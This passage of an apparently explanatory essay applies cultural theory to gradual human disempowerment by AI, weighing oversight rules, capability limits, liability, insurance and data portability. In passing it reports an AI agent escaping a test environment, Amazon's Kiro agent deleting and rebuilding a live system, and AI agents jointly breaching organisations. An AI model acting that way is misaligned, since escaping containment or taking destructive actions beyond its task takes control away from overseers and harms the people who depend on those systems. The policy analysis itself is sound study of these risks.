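# Cultural theory and clumsy solutions as a guide to preventing disempowerment by AI

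## How people could lose influence to AI, and the four ways of organising

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human labour and judgement, without any sudden takeover. Cultural theory is an older theory from anthropology and political science. According to it, people build social life from four ways of organising, each with its own view of nature, people, risk and fairness. Its practitioners have mostly written about topics such as nuclear power, pollution and climate change. Very little published work applies it to AI, so any lessons for preventing gradual disempowerment must largely be inferred. This is still worth trying because people who agree that human influence is at risk disagree about what the danger is and whom to trust with fixing it, and cultural theory is meant to explain such disagreements.

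### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence as firms, governments and individuals follow ordinary incentives, even if no AI system plots against them. In the more familiar scenario, AI systems seize control abruptly. Their argument consists of six claims.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with large societal systems, such as governments and economies, which people shape and which shape what happens to people. They call these systems "fairly aligned", meaning the systems broadly produce what people want. They do not argue that the systems are just, and they stress that nothing inherent keeps them aligned.

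The second claim, on which most of the argument depends, is that people keep these systems aligned in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote, boycott, strike and choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems cannot run without them. A customer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money to spend mainly because somebody needs the customer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. States also depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs human police who might refuse an order.

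The third claim is that AI weakens both supports at once. A strike works because the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, so it stops working when capable AI workers are available. The strikers then lose their leverage, which is whatever a group can withhold (work, votes, money, consent) to make others respond. Votes may last longer as a formality, but politicians could come to rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to explain existing law.

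Fourth, existing systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Online platforms have used testing and recommendation algorithms to make content more addictive, and more capable systems could find more human weaknesses to exploit. Fifth, the systems are connected, so trouble in one spreads to the others. If a government taxes AI profits to pay every citizen an income, people can still eat, but the state gains economic leverage over citizens who used to fund it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the attempt to repair the economy makes everyone more dependent on the state's good behaviour just as the state needs its citizens less.

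The sixth claim is that if the systems together drift away from what people want, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, people stay rich in absolute terms but their share of influence shrinks, and healthy growth figures hide the change. In the harsher version, they cannot compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy on paper.

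The strength of this argument depends a good deal on the second claim. The figures on spending and wages show how heavily the economy relies on people today, but not that human welfare depends on that reliance. The best evidence for the link is only an analogy, though a good one. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, need their citizens' taxes less and tend to answer to them less. Readers who think that constitutions and elections are the main protection for people will find the argument weaker than readers who think that these institutions themselves survive because rulers need the people they govern. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that accounts of this type also assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption.

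*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. These teams might win because they are faster or more skilled, but their work might reflect values that differ systematically from those people would have expressed without AI. People could therefore lose influence even while they still hold all the jobs.

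### Delegation and concentration of influence

Two problems in this story, delegation and concentration of influence, are easy to confuse. Delegation means handing a decision to an AI system, with or without human review. Concentration of influence means that a few firms, states or AI systems gather economic, political or cultural power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the two, noting that debate has often centred on AI concentrating power among a small group of people, but that people may also hand a great deal of power to the AI systems.

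A company delegates decisions when it lets software screen its job applicants, pick its suppliers and route its goods. Automated systems already made some such choices in early 2025, in trading, logistics and product recommendation, though Kulveit and colleagues judged them a small part of economic life. Competition pushes companies to delegate more, because a firm that has a person check every choice is likely to be slower than one that doesn't, and so to lose business.

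An example of concentration is a firm that grows rich by replacing workers with AI, then spends some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion to obtain more favourable rules, which make it richer still. The tobacco industry used its wealth to influence politics and culture in this way for decades without AI. AI developers already have an incentive to resist some regulation to protect future profits.

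Either can happen without the other. A thousand small businesses could leave their purchasing to software without any of them gaining power over the rest. A single firm could keep people in every important decision and still come to dominate a country's politics. So it seems that a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other, though Kulveit and colleagues do not put it this way. Requiring human review would not reduce the dominant firm's power, and breaking up the firm would not make the resulting companies less inclined to automate. The two problems combine when many organisations hand their decisions to the same few AI systems.

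Delegation by itself also falls well short of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have lost for good any realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary handover meets that test. The test depends on whether people can take decisions back, and formal authority does not guarantee that they can. A board may keep the legal right to overrule its software long after its members have lost the competence to do so.

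Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. The partial remedies they list include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, social norms against overly autonomous AI, more representative democratic processes and prediction markets. Someone who trusts regulators will favour the oversight rules, while someone who thinks regulators are much of the problem will look to markets or citizens' assemblies. More evidence about AI may not settle their disagreement, because it is about institutions.

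### Grid and group

Michael Thompson, a British anthropologist, and Marco Verweij, a political scientist, have done much to apply cultural theory to policy. *The Case for Clumsiness* (Thompson and Verweij, 2004) places the theory between rational choice theory and post-structuralism. Rational choice theorists assume that everybody is rational or self-interested in the same way, so they cannot use that trait to explain why people differ. Post-structuralists treat every person and culture as unique, which makes it hard to explain how people from different cultures understand each other. Cultural theorists propose a few basic forms that combine into endless variety, much as a few kinds of particle make up all matter.

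The four ways of organising come from combining two dimensions, grid and group. Grid measures how far the differences between roles constrain what individuals do. It is high where birth, sex, age or office assigns people their roles, and low where people choose roles or compete for them. Group measures how far an overriding commitment to one social unit constrains what individuals think and do. It is higher when members spend more time together and when the unit is harder to join. A monastery whose monks give up their property and depend on the house for everything is an extreme case of high group. Where group is low, people choose their associates as it suits them, but nobody owes them help when they run into trouble.

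The scheme goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas (1921–2007). She is not the Raymond Douglas who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and "Douglas" alone in writing on cultural theory means her. Mary Douglas's essay *Natural Symbols (1973)* (2007), in the magazine The American Interest, illustrates the contrast with family life. In some English families the youngest child goes to bed first and the eldest last, everyone has a fixed place at table, and the children may not negotiate. In others the children can challenge any command and the family might eat anywhere.

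Setting each dimension to high or low gives four combinations (critics ask why two sliding scales should produce exactly four kinds of anything):

| | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| High grid | Fatalism: assigned roles, no group to rely on | Hierarchy: ranked roles inside a binding group |
| Low grid | Individualism: free bargaining between individuals | Egalitarianism: a binding group without ranks |

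A solidarity is one of these ways of organising, along with the beliefs that justify it. Other writers use "ways of life", "cultures" or "cultural biases" to mean much the same thing. Mary Douglas came to prefer "positional" for hierarchy and "enclave" for egalitarianism.

In a hierarchy, such as an army or a civil service, people hold ranked positions in a body to which they owe loyalty. They regard nature as stable within certain limits and dangerous beyond them, and they believe that experts can discover those limits. They see human beings as flawed but redeemable by firm, long-lasting institutions. They think a fair share is one that matches a person's rank or, in the modern version, the person's needs as judged by a dispassionate authority. So they want certified experts to locate nature's limits and regulations to keep activity inside them. If something still goes wrong, hierarchists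 blame whoever broke the rules, or the absence of a rule, according to Davidson (2024) in *Cultural theory and political philosophy*.

Individualism has neither rank nor lasting membership. Individualists see nature as benign and able to recover from whatever people do to it, so they think it safe to learn by trial and error. They see people as self-seeking, but this does not worry them much, because self-seeking people who meet repeatedly have good reason to deal honestly. They trust others until someone cheats, and then retaliate in kind. They think it fair that those who put the most in get the most out, as shareholders do. Davidson describes the same attitude as equality of opportunity. Individualists want institutions that work with market forces, for instance by scrapping subsidies that harm the environment.

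Egalitarians belong to strong groups, as hierarchists do, but share the individualist's dislike of rank. Thompson and Verweij's example is Earth First!, an environmental movement that refuses to have formal leaders or a highly paid professional staff. Egalitarians see nature as fragile and intricately connected, so that a small disturbance may cause a disaster. They believe people are caring by nature until coercive institutions, including both markets and hierarchies, corrupt them. They think fairness requires equal outcomes as well as equal starting points. Their approach to management is precautionary, so nobody should go ahead with an activity until they can show that it is harmless. They also think the people affected by a decision should make it together, as locally as possible. When something fails, egalitarians tend to blame "the system", where an individualist would blame a person.

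Unlike people who favour the other three ways of organising, fatalists rarely argue for anything in public. Rules and assigned roles constrain them, and they have no group to support them. They see no order in nature. They think other people are fickle and untrustworthy and that life will never be fair, so they respond to any plan for managing things better by asking why they should bother. Thompson and Verweij point out that this is sensible enough for people who have never been treated in good faith. Someone who deals with a stranger only once does best by cheating first.

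Mary Douglas, in *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory* (a lecture from late in her life; the online copy is dated 2023), puts prisoners, the very poor and strictly supervised servants in this corner, along with the Queen of England because of the protocol around her. Nobody asks such people for their opinion or takes them seriously in argument. Douglas also describes how people arrive there as an economy develops, when new landlords push some off the land and others cannot find work in the new industries. People who were once active and responsible run out of options and become apathetic. Douglas attributed this apathy to the constraints people faced in the present, and disagreed with economists, who often attributed it to traditional culture.

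Living through gradual disempowerment would be close to this, though neither she nor Kulveit and colleagues made the comparison. People would face more and more rules that they had no part in making, and would belong to no group that could hurt anyone by refusing to cooperate. If that is right, public fatalism would result partly from lost leverage, and urging people to be more civically engaged would do little to reduce it.

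The usual explanation for why a view of nature goes along with a way of organising is that each supports the other. A belief in safe limits that experts can measure suits an organisation with experts at the top, and years of working in such an organisation make the belief feel like common sense. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015), which compares several social theories with findings from brain research, adds that people keep checking their beliefs against what happens and move to another solidarity when the two differ too much, usually after a serious surprise. Davidson prefers a different explanation, in which biases such as optimism and pessimism produce both the view of nature and the politics.

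### Where the theory came from

Mary Douglas first set out grid and group in *Natural Symbols* (1970; the title of her later essay uses the date of a revised edition). She adapted Basil Bernstein's two-dimensional scheme for families to make sure that anthropologists were comparing like with like. Her paper "Cultural Bias" (1978) turned the idea into a method other researchers could apply. According to the book *Mary Douglas*, her fellow anthropologists "responded with a shrug", and she began taking the scheme to other fields.

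Risk researchers took up cultural theory. Aaron Wildavsky, an American policy analyst, could not understand why the public had gone from great confidence in nuclear power to opposing it within two decades. He invited Douglas to New York, and together they wrote *Risk and Culture* (1982). They looked at how people who feared a technology and people who didn't organised themselves, whereas psychologists at the time explained such fear by looking at the individual mind. Activists gave the book hostile reviews, with some justification. Douglas's essay concedes that she and Wildavsky had a negative view of egalitarian groups and that it showed. She later called for a fresh study of these groups. The theory's early picture of egalitarians as good at disruption and bad at administration therefore calls for some caution.

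Grid and group was a static map until Thompson, Richard Ellis and Wildavsky turned it into a theory in *Cultural Theory* (1990). They held that every society contains all four solidarities, that each defines itself against the other three, and that the conflict between them never ends and drives change. They also argued, and Douglas agreed, that one solidarity may dominate but must not silence the others.

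### Settings, not personalities

In cultural theory, calling someone an egalitarian is shorthand for how that person acts in a given setting. Cultural theorists reject reading the four descriptions as a personality test. Favre and Sornette (2016), in *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings*, set out the "multiple selves" hypothesis, which holds that a person may live under different solidarities in different parts of life. A nurse may follow the chain of command on the ward, haggle over a used car at the weekend, sit as an equal in a housing co-operative and feel helpless when dealing with the tax office.

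Thompson and Verweij go further and call social life fractal, meaning that the same four patterns recur at every scale, from households and football clubs to international regimes. Applying this to AI is an inference, but it would mean that governments are not only hierarchical, technology companies not only individualist and campaigners not only egalitarian. An AI company probably has ranks, internal rivalries, dissenting staff and some employees who have stopped expecting anyone to listen. A change of rules or incentives could strengthen any of these.

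If all four solidarities turn up everywhere, policymakers must either work with their disagreement or override it. In *Clumsy solutions for a complex world*, Verweij, Mary Douglas and colleagues (2006) favour working with it, arguing that each solidarity holds some wisdom that the others miss. A clumsy solution is a policy in which every solidarity's view is heard and the others respond to it, though they never agree on what the problem is. An elegant solution takes one solidarity's definition of the problem and optimises for that alone.

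## The hierarchical answer: rules, oversight and limits set by authority

Hierarchists believe that there are safe limits and that experts can discover them. Applied to AI, this would mean that some delegation is harmless but too much is dangerous, and that a competent authority should find the limit and keep everyone within it. The people who argue this way about AI rarely mention cultural theory, and several of them run AI companies. If solidarities belong to settings rather than to people, the same chief executive can compete hard for customers in one setting and ask for a regulator in another.

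### Delegation as a commons problem

The argument starts from the fact that a firm that gives up control to software bears only a small part of the resulting harm. Imagine 100 firms, each able to save £10 million a year by dismissing the staff who review its software's decisions. Each firm's dismissals make society a little less able to steer itself, which does £50 million of harm, spread equally across all 100 firms. A firm that dismisses its reviewers therefore saves £10 million and bears only £500,000 of the harm it causes, so it profits whatever the others do. But once all 100 have done it, each has saved £10 million and lost £50 million. These figures are made up, but overfishing and air pollution have the same structure.

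Restraint also puts firms at a competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms with strict human oversight could become unable to compete at all, so a conscientious firm might close without having protected anything.

AI developers describe their own race in similar terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help create the means of slowing AI development. The signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Their statement is about building more capable models, whereas gradual disempowerment depends just as much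 on how millions of ordinary employers use them. The case for an authority looks stronger for delegation to AI than for the race between developers, because millions of employers could not strike a bargain among themselves, as a handful of developers conceivably could.

Societies can also manage a commons by charging for damage or by letting the users write their own rules. Hierarchists would answer that nobody knows how to price a lost share of control, and that the users are too many and too scattered to agree on rules.

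### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

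The high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In the Council's announcement, which the EEAS (the EU's diplomatic service) published as *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cypriot minister called the new law "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The commons problem therefore seems to recur among governments, which compete for investment much as firms compete for customers. A government that enforces oversight alone may fear losing investment to other countries.

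Article 14 comes closer than the American laws below to addressing the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment, because it keeps someone with the power to refuse involved in the decision. But its stated purpose is only to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that leaves its purchasing and investment to software may threaten none of these and still add to the loss of human influence. The duty also applies to each system separately, so nobody has to ask how many decisions machines now make in total.

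### American laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance. Developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident such as a loss of control, according to Fisher Phillips, another law firm. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

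The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. It allows 72 hours for an incident report, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026). It is also the first of the three laws to require an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both the audits and the framework duty for large developers.

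The instruments build on one another. Outsiders can hold a company to the promises in its published framework, an auditor can check whether the company keeps them, and the authority can learn from incident reports where they were too weak. Brookings, a research institute, describes California's approach as starting with transparency to gather the evidence that later regulation will need. Under the Illinois bill, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must also cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models. This matters because a developer that hands its own research to AI does so out of public view.

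However, all three laws are about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident. An employer could replace its entire workforce with AI, or a legislature could let AI draft every bill, and none of the three laws would require anyone to report it.

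Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers a stronger version of the hierarchical answer. It proposes a regulator, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that would require outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power and could block the release of those that fail. The proposal limits these powers to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Loss of control here seems to cover systems that their operators cannot restrain, but not people willingly handing decisions over to AI.

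Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei discusses human influence, or leverage in the sense used by Kulveit and colleagues. He suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and he warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. Neither issue falls within the powers he would give the new regulator.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

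On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without inspections or penalties, compliance would be effectively voluntary, and the commons argument predicts that voluntary restraint will fail. OpenAI reports that it paused training of its most capable models in September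 after an AI agent escaped a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a text, so better models have lower perplexity. To compute it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each word that actually came next, average these values, and raise *e* to the result. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words.

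Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but doubts that a limit can be based on perplexity. Developers calculate it on the raw model, before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a cap on perplexity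 could at most halve the pace of progress.

The proposal addresses human influence more directly than the state laws do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future. But the limits apply to superintelligence, and AI does not have to be superintelligent to replace an accountant. Employers could remove people from most decisions while every model stayed below the first limit. At best, such limits would give societies more time to adapt.

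### Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Article 14 depends on reviewers noticing when the machine is wrong. Experiments in medicine suggest that reviewers often don't, even when they know they may trust it too much. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who saw the unaltered advice. The trial was small, but it is directly relevant to the European rule because awareness of automation bias is one of the rule's safeguards.

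Experienced reviewers are better at resisting bad suggestions from an AI system, but they are still often misled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills that AI looks likely to take over. If reviewers need long practice to resist bad suggestions, there may then be fewer good reviewers as the need for them grows.

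Human review takes time, and as AI systems become more capable it is also likely to make decisions less accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where the person was better and worsen them where the AI was. A hierarchist can reply that the reviewer's purpose is to keep a person involved in the decision, and that this is worth some mistakes. That position is reasonable, but it is not in Article 14, and a firm that has to pay for the mistakes will want to keep the reviewer's role as small as the law allows.

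Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that required review often serves to shield organizations from liability, because the employee who clicked "approve" takes the blame. In their view, real oversight requires that reviewers know why the system proposes an action and whether anyone can undo it, that they have time to think, and that the software enforces their refusals. In one of their cases, from December 2025, engineers assigned Amazon's coding tool Kiro to fix a defect, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon required two people to approve such changes by engineers but had not extended the rule to AI agents. Amazon attributed the outage to user error.

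A few cases cannot show how common such failures are, and hierarchists could treat them as a list of improvements to make. For example, engineers can deny an AI agent permission to alter a live system instead of just telling it to leave the system alone. But good review is slow, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI labour at the speed and scale they expect it to reach. The evidence points towards reviewing a small number of decisions carefully, and the authority would have to choose which ones.

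### Who controls the authority, and who can afford it

Egalitarians would object first to who chooses the rules. They could suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, because AI companies have been closely involved in these rules from the start. Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass all three state laws, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". This does not prove capture, since a company can sincerely want rules that bind it. But it may help explain why the rules cover weapons and runaway systems, on which companies and the public largely agree, and barely address the companies' own power. In Illinois the developer also hires its own auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies hire their own financial auditors too, with mixed results.

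The second part of the objection is that experts and officials settle matters among themselves while the people affected can do nothing. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, read 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They distinguish a duty that an agency owes to its superiors from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right. Such protections are also easy to withdraw. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to notify people and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements while keeping the agencies' inventories of their AI systems. Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a review of public records in which fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements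 could be verified as implemented.

Hierarchists can fairly reply to part of this that when nobody implements the rules, the authority needs better staffing, and that a right of appeal is worth little without an office that can enforce the result. They can also offer whistleblower protection, published audit results and Amodei's proposed safeguards against political favouritism to guard against capture. These measures make misconduct easier to see, but they give the public no say in which risks count, which egalitarians would decide through public participation.

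Individualists worry that rules entrench the largest firms. Every company has to write a framework, hire an auditor and staff a reporting line, but a large one can spread the cost over more sales. If they are right, rules meant to remedy delegation could worsen the concentration of influence. Large firms object to rules too. OpenAI, for example, has argued that almost all uses of today's AI should face minimal additional regulation, and that developers should not have to deal with a "50-state patchwork".

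The hierarchical reply is to exempt small firms. Illinois imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus extends some of the lighter documentation rules for small firms to somewhat larger ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Exemptions answer the objection fairly well for disclosure rules. They work less well for Amodei's proposed power to block releases, because a threshold based on computing power would start to apply to a challenger at about the time it began to threaten the leaders.

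Individualists also doubt that any regulator knows enough to find the safe limit. Amodei concedes the point, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, and says it is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency. The dispute over perplexity supports this doubt, since scientists at two leading companies, with better data than any government has, disagree about how to measure what they want to limit. Amodei proposes writing binding rules only for dangers that are clearly defined, and tightening the rules as new dangers emerge. This approach suits risks that show up in tests but not gradual disempowerment, because by the time the evidence is clear, people may no longer have the power to demand the rules.

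## The individualist answer: prices, liability and competition

Individualists do not think anyone can find the safe limit that hierarchists want an authority to find, because nobody knows in advance which uses of AI will serve people. A hospital may discover that software is good at reading scans and bad at handling complaints, and an insurer may discover the reverse. So individualists would let many people try, make those who cause harm pay for it, and keep power open to challenge by making it easy for customers and rivals to leave. Firms would then have their own reasons to stop using AI for jobs it does badly.

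These mechanisms still need a state to run the courts and enforce property rights. But individualists much prefer courts to taxes on automation or subsidies for human workers. A state can make companies pay for damage without having to predict it, but to set a tax or subsidy rate well, it would need to know what a lost share of human control is worth.

### Making companies pay for delegated decisions

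Suppose a lender lets software decide who gets a loan. If the lender never has to pay for wrong decisions, it will save on wages by automating even where the software is poor. Once it has to pay, it has a reason to compare the cost of a reviewer with the compensation the reviewer would save, and it can do this separately for each kind of decision, using information that no regulator has.

Liability worked on a small scale in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In 2024 a tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani think liability worked here because the harm was discrete, the victim identifiable and the chain of causes simple. When an AI agent does harm, the causes may lie in its training, its permissions and the data it received, and no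 single company controls them all. A victim who must prove that a particular company was careless may have little chance of winning.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission then dropped the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that some lawmakers and member states tried to save it and failed. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

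The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not carelessness. The text published by the Council of the European Union treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, and cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

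However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim under it by themselves, though victims may be able to sue under other laws. It would cover a smart heater that starts a fire but not software that wrongly refuses someone a mortgage. Gradual disempowerment has much more to do with decisions like the mortgage refusal than with accidents like the fire.

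In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back AI liability rules. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Liability may be an individualist remedy, but egalitarians also like it because a right to sue gives ordinary people leverage over a large company, and many people who favour markets would rather not pay for damage. One Green member also wants liability to cover testing and development. Recent incidents with AI agents have made that question more pressing, as Jahangir (2026) points out in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

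American courts are applying older laws to delegated decisions. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening tools from Workday, a personnel software company, and was rejected every time. He and three other named applicants are suing Workday for discrimination. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court has let them treat Workday as the employers' agent, but only for what its own AI does, not for criteria that an employer chose. Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

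Nobody has proved discrimination yet, and the court will not hear the request for a full class action until March 2027. Still, the ruling points towards a division of liability that individualists would like, with supplier and employer each paying for the part they control. But evidence is hard to get, because the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data on the grounds that it belongs to the employers.

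### Insurance as a price on delegation

A company can pay for the harm it causes only if it has the money, and a rare but enormous claim could bankrupt it. Insurance is meant to deal with this. An insurer charges riskier customers more and profits from helping them become safer, so a careless company pays for its carelessness before anything goes wrong.

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered AI losses because they did not mention them. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers rely on most customers not having the same accident at the same time, and they have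 few past AI losses from which to calculate a premium.

Berkley, another insurer, has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal (2026) that she expects insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly, although some may charge an extra premium for the risk instead.

An individualist can see the exclusions as good news. They end a hidden subsidy from cautious policyholders to reckless ones, and a firm that automates must now carry the risk or buy separate cover. When insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, a large market in cyber insurance grew up. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to offer similar cover for AI, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It plans to monitor its customers' AI agents,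 block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

But a firm might also automate without insurance and go bankrupt when the claims arrive, leaving its victims with nothing. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. That would only work if insurers were willing to sell it, and many now seem to want to stop.

### Making it easy to leave

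Customers who can leave a company can punish it without going to court. AI may make leaving harder, because an assistant that has worked for someone for years has a record of that person's contacts, habits and finances, and a new one starts without it. Data portability is the right to take that record to a rival. Interoperability means that competing services work together, so that someone who switches can still communicate with people who stayed.

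EU law gives people a right to a portable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, but this right probably doesn't cover what an assistant has inferred about them. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to let customers switch. Competition authorities can also block mergers and stop dominant firms from shutting out rivals.

These rules are hard to apply because large companies can have good reasons for keeping others out. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, a bank with $5.1 trillion in assets, announced that it was blocking outside AI agents from its customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank did not want "rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). AI agents can be dangerous. In one recent criminal campaign, three of them allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations. Blocking agents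 helps protect customers from theft, but it also shields the bank from services that might help those customers move their money elsewhere.

JPMorgan does let customers share data through approved providers, and other banks allow more access. In August 2026 Scalable Capital, a German bank, began letting customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their portfolios and place trades. The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. This seems a better model for competition policy than a general right of access, because it limits what an agent can do without limiting which company's agent the customer can use.

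### AI agents that answer to their users

Individualists can accept a good deal of delegation if the AI works for the person who delegates. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would faithfully argue for people's interests while keeping up with the competition that is replacing people. A tenant's AI delegate, for instance, could compare a lease with thousands of others and bargain with the landlord's software at the same speed.

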